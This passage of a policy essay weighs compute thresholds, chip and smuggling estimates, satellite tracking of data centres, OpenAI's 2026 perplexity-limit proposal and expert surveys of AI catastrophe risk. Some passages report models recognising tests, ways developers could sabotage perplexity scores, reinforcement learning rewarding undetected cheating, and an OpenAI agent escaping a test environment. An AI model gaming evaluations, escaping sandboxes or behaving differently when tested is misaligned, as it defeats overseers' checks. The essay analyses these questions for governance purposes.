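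Meanwhile, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold also catches a growing number of models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to MLex. People who agree that the threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to regulate only the most advanced models, but it should fall if the purpose is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability.

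### Compute that the training figure leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use more compute for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards good results. The California and New York definitions include this later training, and Cooley points out that it could push a model over the threshold. But an outsider who knows only a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on would still underestimate the total.

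None of these thresholds covers the compute used when someone runs the model. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score rose when it wrote out its reasoning, with no change in its training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model could reason for a million tokens with about 8 × 10^17 operations, or one part in 45 million of its training compute. A user could use a hundred times as much on one difficult problem, and a regulator who looked only at the training figure would see no difference.

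Distillation causes a larger error. A developer trains a small model on answers and explanations generated by a stronger one. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of this output would take 3.6 × 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the total in the example. The small model would probably not match the stronger one at everything, but it could acquire abilities that took far more compute to create. If the stronger model belonged to a rival, a government could gain those abilities without adding a chip to its own count.

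### Estimates of Chinese chip production

Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Estimates of its output come from Epoch AI, a Japan Times report citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, and American officials. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) covers congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report on figures the White House considered when it decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip.

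| Source | Year | Ascend output |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips |
| The Japan Times | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies, including existing stock |
| White House figures, in the House Select Committee on China's letter | 2026 | "A few million" of one model, the 910C |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips |
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 2025 | 200,000 chips |

Some of the disagreement is about units. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's main chips contain two, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips.

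Analysts also disagree about what limits Huawei's production of AI chips. Epoch AI thinks it is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. It estimated how many chips each source of memory could support, including old stockpiles and smuggled parts, and added them up. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that the factories making the processor dies could produce tens of millions a year if they made nothing else. Both could be right, since a working AI chip needs both a die and memory.

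The estimates also had political uses, much like the Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles. A low figure supports the claim that American export controls are working, while a high one supports the argument that American companies might as well sell chips to China because it will soon have plenty anyway.

Analysts agree more closely on Huawei's relative output than on the number of chips it makes, and the two estimates here both put it far behind. Epoch AI converts its 2026 figure for Huawei into 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make 1 to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States.

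### Smuggled chips and national shares

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

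Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first started with indictments and press reports about missing or diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median was 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, and its median was 700,000. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that comes to light, for which Epoch AI's assumptions ranged from 10% to 80%.

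Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

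Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although customs records often disagree for other reasons.

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Its smuggling report implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 2.7 million by adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and the use of Western cloud services, which Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave out. A companion ChinaTalk article estimates how much compute China's AI companies need and gets 2.8 million, but its author admits this method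 involves more guesswork. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information is available.

Mistakes in American data can be just as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organisation removed about a million H100-equivalents from its world total because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from another category. The error was 5% of the world total, but equal to about half of China's stock.

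The choice of unit also affects the count. Hanso (2025) reports that China aimed to reach 300 exaflops (300 × 10^18 operations a second) in 2025, measured in 32-bit operations. That equals about 4.5 million H100s, but an analyst who mistook it for an 8-bit figure would get only about 150,000. H100-equivalents also leave out memory and the connections between chips, which greatly affect how well chips run models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

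### What satellites can show about data centres

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units on satellite images, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove. They then infer the number of chips from the power and the type of chip the owner probably installed. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

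The method works in China as well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The analysts concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because its fans looked blurred in the image, as moving fans do. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The chip estimate is less certain than the power estimate because it depends partly on a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied.

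Misidentified equipment can cause large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with an interval of 30% to 79%. Rivals would also need a method that both could repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public documents do not explain in detail how to read the images.

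Even a perfect count of chips would not show how they are used. From above, the buildings at the Horinger site would look much the same whether Huawei was training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. If the site's chips ran at 40% of their theoretical maximum, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days. A 90-megawatt site with similar chips would need about five weeks, and Epoch AI warns that it can miss sites smaller than 100 megawatts.

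Cloud companies know more about who rents their chips, but the state laws make no use of that knowledge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws apply only to developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered companies that supply compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) summarise her objections that training compute may be a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

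Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds for a limited purpose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on their work to describe compute as an "initial filter" that selects models for regulators to examine more closely, including what each model can do and how much harm it might cause. Compute suits this purpose because it is relatively easy to measure and a developer can calculate it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

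This is a good answer to Hooker's point about risk when the filter catches a harmless model, since the developer only has to run some unnecessary tests. It is a weaker answer when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, as a distilled model might. The Commission can deal with some of those cases because it can also classify models that fall below it, if someone notices them. Hooker's point about obsolescence has held up so far. The Commission can change the threshold on its own authority, but 10^25 was still the figure in the law in July 2026.

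The defence has a further problem between rivals. A filter is useful because a closer examination follows. Within one country, a regulator can require that examination, but Washington and Beijing would have to let each other test their most advanced models. If they refused, as Vaynman and Volpe expect, they would have only the filter.

### A limit on chips without an agreed danger

A chip count could still support a limit that each side can check. The United States and China would not have to agree on how dangerous AI is, just as New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads without stating how many people they could kill. Both governments could count chips in H100-equivalents, calculated from each chip's specifications. This unit is crude, but so was New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead.

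Agreeing on a starting figure would be harder. China would have to declare smuggled chips, or the United States would have to accept a total it believed was too low. The first SALT agreement avoided a similar problem by freezing construction of new silos, and governments could do the same with large data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, which leaves time for satellites to find them. But a freeze would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China, so Beijing would probably reject it. In 1972, by contrast, the Soviet Union had more land-based missile launchers than the United States.

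A freeze on buildings would also leave both countries free to replace the chips inside them. Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, so a country could multiply its compute without any change easily visible by satellite. To prevent this, negotiators would have to lower the permitted power with each new generation or send inspectors to count the chips. Inspectors could count chips without seeing a model's code or training data, so Vaynman and Volpe's objection would apply less strongly than it does to inspecting the models.

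## The 2026 proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that competing AI companies base common limits partly on how well their models predict text. Unlike a training-compute threshold, such a limit would apply to what the training achieved, regardless of how much computing it took. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down together, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that this left open how they would measure the pace. Within two weeks of Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures that such companies usually keep secret, but they had not agreed on a limit.

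### How log-perplexity works

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text by giving a probability to every token it knows. To test the model, a developer takes held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, L, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

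L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose that each word is one token and that a model, given "I", assigns a probability of 0.2 to "really", then 0.5 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the model's score is their average, 1.54. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 and the other words the same probabilities would score 1.30. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

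Perplexity itself is e^L. For the first model it is about 4.6, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a program needs fewer bits to store what it can predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) uses this equivalence to argue that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of text. If he is right, progress in compression should reveal more about future abilities than a test of any one skill. Perplexity has also lasted better than most benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

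However, a better score does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose only two tokens could come next. One model picks the right token 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Another is right only 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 80%. The first model's log-perplexity is 0.47 and the second's is 0.43. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score.

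### OpenAI's curve and Pachocki's window

Pachocki published his essay on 22 November with scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested the models on held-out code from its own internal software. The first column of figures below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others are calculated from it. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the correct tokens.

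| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would be as large a step as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though the difference looks small. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear in the window and warns that developers may not be testing for them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The window is therefore an extrapolation from recent experience, without a calculation like McNamara's for additional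 warheads.

He expects safety testing to become harder at the same time, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested and current auditing methods will work less well. One of those methods is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

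A limit of this kind ends when researchers solve a problem, which could happen in months or never. That suits a danger from the technology itself, since waiting would achieve little if developers understood their models no better when the limit ended. But companies would also have to agree on when they had reached the milestone, and Pachocki offers no measure comparable to perplexity for deciding that.

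Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Outside the company, Ajeya Cotra of METR also supported it, calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Tenobrus, who was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because AI progress increasingly comes from using compute more efficiently. This gives perplexity an advantage over the European and American compute thresholds, which a developer can stay below by training an equally good model with less compute.

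### The break in the curve

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR published an analysis of the 13 models whose scores OpenAI had released. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The analysis excluded an unreleased internal model that also appeared on OpenAI's chart.

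Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach the top of Pachocki's window in under five months at the faster of the two rates and in about two years and nine months at the slower one. Negotiators who expected the faster rate would have to agree on a limit almost immediately. But that rate is based on only nine months of data, and METR asked for more data to help interpret it.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data. He is also concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected the scores after it changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

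If the new tokens were 5% longer, a model that predicted code as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.956 instead of 0.91. That difference would hide about two years of progress at METR's slower rate, so progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. Something else might have exaggerated that fall. For example, if the held-out files include code that OpenAI's models wrote, related models may predict that code unusually well.

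The break could also be real but temporary. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By this account, OpenAI applied its accumulated improvements and unused computing power in a few large training runs. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for omitting it.

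This explanation accounts for both the flat years and the sudden fall. It also implies that progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, which future models could test. Pachocki, however, thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

METR returned to the subject on 5 December because other measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index, show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggested explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. A model that makes better use of long reasoning can score higher on a benchmark without predicting any single token better, so the two kinds of measure need not speed up together. METR described this as a hypothesis and said it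 had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. If it is correct, neither measure is faulty, but a government tracking perplexity would see a sudden acceleration in 2026 that one tracking the indexes would not.

### Tokens, bytes and a shared text

On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that companies cannot directly compare their scores. Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Short tokens are easier to predict because a model that has seen the first part of a word can often guess the rest. Anthropic's models therefore get lower scores per token, and a fixed limit would stop them sooner than equally good models from OpenAI.

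Suppose that one company's model scores 0.80 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, where a byte is about one letter or symbol of code. Another company's model scores 0.70 per token, but its tokens average only 3 bytes. Dividing by the length of the tokens gives a fairer comparison:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
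| Log-perplexity per byte | 0.200 | 0.233 |
| Size of a million-byte file after ideal compression | about 36,000 bytes | about 42,000 bytes |

The second model has the lower score per token but is the worse predictor. A limit of 0.75 per token would require the company with the worse predictor to stop while its competitor continued. A limit of 0.20 per byte, equivalent to 0.80 per token for the first company and 0.60 for the second, would treat them equally.

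Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who defended OpenAI's idea, replied to Manheim that it was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right that the arithmetic was easy. But Manheim also complained about fairness in negotiation, because he thought a company acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why a common rule needs correcting.

A per-byte unit would be enough only if every company used the same text. OpenAI's internal code is a poor candidate, since other companies cannot see it and OpenAI's models may have learned the style of the company's programmers. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) created Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 546 English-language and programming sources, because earlier evaluations relied on the assumption that a score on one body of text would carry over to others.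 Raschka mentions adding more code to the training data as one source of gains in pretraining. A developer could do this to improve its model's score on code without improving the model's predictions of chemistry papers or diplomatic cables.

A broad collection like Paloma would reduce this problem, but negotiators would still have to choose what went into it. An English-language collection would make a model trained mainly on Chinese look weaker than it was. A separate Chinese collection would not solve the problem. The usual encoding uses three bytes for a Chinese character and one for an English letter, so scores per byte in the two languages would not be comparable.

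Publishing the text would let anyone repeat the measurement, but it would also let developers train on the text. If an outside body kept the text secret, either developers would have to give that body access to their unreleased models, or the body would have to trust developers with the text. Once a limit existed, developers would have reason to score badly, which they could do by keeping similar text out of the training data.

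### Altman and Brockman's principles

Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that the company should keep building smarter AI but that people should limit the capability gap between themselves and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its principles, as quoted by Downes (2026), are that "there should be evolving limits" on this gap and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

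The post proposing the limit described perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). It said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it did not specify the threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

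This is too harsh a reading of the principles, since a rule that stops development until a company demonstrates adequate safeguards could be very strict. It is a fairer description of what OpenAI had committed to by then, because without a value for the first threshold, no model the company trained could break the rule.

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, but perplexity ranks models by how well they predict tokens. That scale has no obvious human level from which to measure the gap, because a person's score at guessing the next token of OpenAI's code would be a poor guide to that person's intelligence. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

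### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), it published its own pretraining loss curve "in kind" and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, showed the two companies' curves on separate charts, and loss fell over time in both. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

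Perplexity does not capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At the average rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for Epoch AI's index, the 22-point difference is about 20 months of progress. A perplexity limit that permitted GPT-4o would probably have permitted o3 as well.

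OpenAI's own curve supports this objection. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to training done after pretraining and to the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, mostly of mathematics and programming. Pachocki acknowledges in his essay that a model's perplexity does not fall when it writes out its reasoning.

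He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and adding a limit on capability after reinforcement learning would close much of the gap. However, the other measurements would presumably include benchmarks, which have disputed harnesses and stay useful only briefly. Perplexity was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid benchmarks.

Developers might also game a loss limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, suggested that a developer could raise a model's perplexity with almost no loss of useful ability. Suppose a model's log-perplexity is 0.70 and the limit requires at least 0.76. If the developer makes the model give about 6% of its probability to nonsense tokens, each correct token's probability falls by about 6% and log-perplexity rises by about 0.06. The model's first choice of token would almost always stay the same, and the developer could remove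 the alteration after the test. An inspector would probably notice the trick by examining the model's full predictions, but could not detect it from the score alone.

Manheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but conceded that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Both men thought a limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate.

Kaplan's objection about incentives may be the most serious. The limit is meant to give safety researchers more time, but if companies could not improve pretraining beyond a certain point, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which those researchers find hardest to make safe. That could make models harder to control, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes a check, including cheating that the check fails to detect.

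Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica notes in his summary of Anthropic's position. When the limit rose, they could apply those methods all at once. If gw is right about OpenAI, the 2026 break in the curve shows what happens when a company uses two years of accumulated research in a few months. Stein-Perlman worries that if China stole the accumulated methods, the American companies would probably abandon their restraint.

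Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Perplexity does not directly measure how much of the research AI is doing. Lorica argues that this share and developers' ability to monitor the systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

### Pauses without a common number

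The companies had already restrained themselves in ways that required no agreed measure of capability. Constantin reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 November, hours before Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones.

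These pauses are evidence against the strong version of the argument, that rivals cannot restrain themselves without a common measure. The evidence is weak because the pauses were short and each company chose its own terms. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules were necessary to keep cautious companies from falling behind. That fits the weaker version, that a common measure would help restraint last.

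A waiting period is also easier to state than a perplexity limit, since everyone agrees how long 14 days is, but it may not be easier to verify. A satellite image of a data centre would not show whether the chips were pretraining a new model, and only the company knows when it first used a model in its own research.

### Disclosure before a common unit

When the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged figures under SALT II, they had already agreed what counted as a launcher, and American satellites had been photographing Soviet silos for years. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged figures before they had an agreed measure or a way to check each other's results. Each sacrificed some secrecy, since its disclosure gave competitors a better idea of its progress, and Kaplan's reply shows that one company's openness can prompt another's. Mowshowitz thinks scores are useful even when companies cannot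 compare them, because each company's curve still shows whether its own progress is speeding up.

Disclosure can also commit a company to a figure that others can use against it. The commitment here is loose, because OpenAI's scores apply to what it calls its current main evaluation dataset, and switching datasets would change all of them. By 5 December the two companies had not adopted a shared text or a per-byte unit, which would have let them put their models on a single chart.

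Outsiders could not check the scores either. METR's analysis started from numbers OpenAI had published, and nothing visible from outside a company reveals a model's pretraining loss. An auditor would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a text the developer had not seen. This would be more intrusive than counting silos, although the auditor could run the test on the company's own computers without taking a copy of the model.

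The only specific level under discussion was Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, which he gave as a forecast of new capabilities and did not propose as a limit. To use it as a limit, the companies would first have to convert it into a common unit. They would also have to decide how dangerous a model at that level would be, because perplexity does not measure how much harm a model could do or how likely that harm is.

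## Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Perplexity, benchmark scores and training compute describe a model, but they don't measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Researchers have tried to estimate that chance, often called "p(doom)", by asking experts. The answers cover almost the whole possible range. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

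### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. Most participants also received one of three questions, assigned at random, that each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

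| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. People can therefore truthfully quote 16% to sound alarming or 5% to sound calm.

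The third answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of three percentage points between the means of groups this large, and a similar gap appeared in the 2022 survey. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Wording also affected the dates that respondents gave. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it named years and asked for probabilities, the answer was 34 years away. The form of the question mattered more than where respondents had studied, since those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this level of AI only 11 years earlier than the others did. In an earlier experiment that Grace and colleagues cite,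 college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was put. They gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University in which people attending an event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the first question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than average, and AI had also advanced considerably since 2023.

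### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within a few years. Participants forecast individually, then discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. The Institute rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

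Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* puts the median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The table lists the tournament's other estimates for AI and nuclear war. Catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

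| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that risk | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% | about 7 |

Four months of organised persuasion did not close these gaps. The specialists knew more about AI, but people may be more likely to specialise in a technology's dangers if they already think it is dangerous. The superforecasters had earned their better forecasting records on questions very unlike this one.

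### Surveys and panels of 2025 and 2026

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested how well experts knew the safety literature, to help explain why they disagree. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to core safety concepts. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. The arguments may have persuaded them, but people who are already worried also have more reason to study the subject, so the correlation does not show that sceptics would worry more if they read more.

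In June 2026 two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within about five years. The survey defined "catastrophic" differently from the tournament, so its results, which sound far more alarming, are not directly comparable. Its definition covered more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion (a single bad hurricane can cost that much), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

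The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more regular exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts each month, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters largely agreed about AI's progress in spring 2026. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

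The experts and superforecasters also agreed about the size of AI's effects. The panel used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. However, the scale measures how much a technology changes society and does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a cure for most diseases and a catastrophe could both score 9.

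The panel's next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, returned to the tournament's threshold, the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population. For many questions, panelists had to assume a particular pace of AI progress. Two people may give different probabilities of catastrophe only because they expect different rates of progress, so having them assume the same pace shows whether they also disagree about the danger itself.

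Even careful surveys are easy to misreport. Before it was corrected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* treated the answers to one question as probabilities of a given scenario. The question actually asked how many panellists would later say that the scenario had come about. A forecaster can expect a quarter of the panel to describe progress as rapid without giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

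### Why debate did not close the gap

In April and May 2023 the Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work together for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had referred them. Both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

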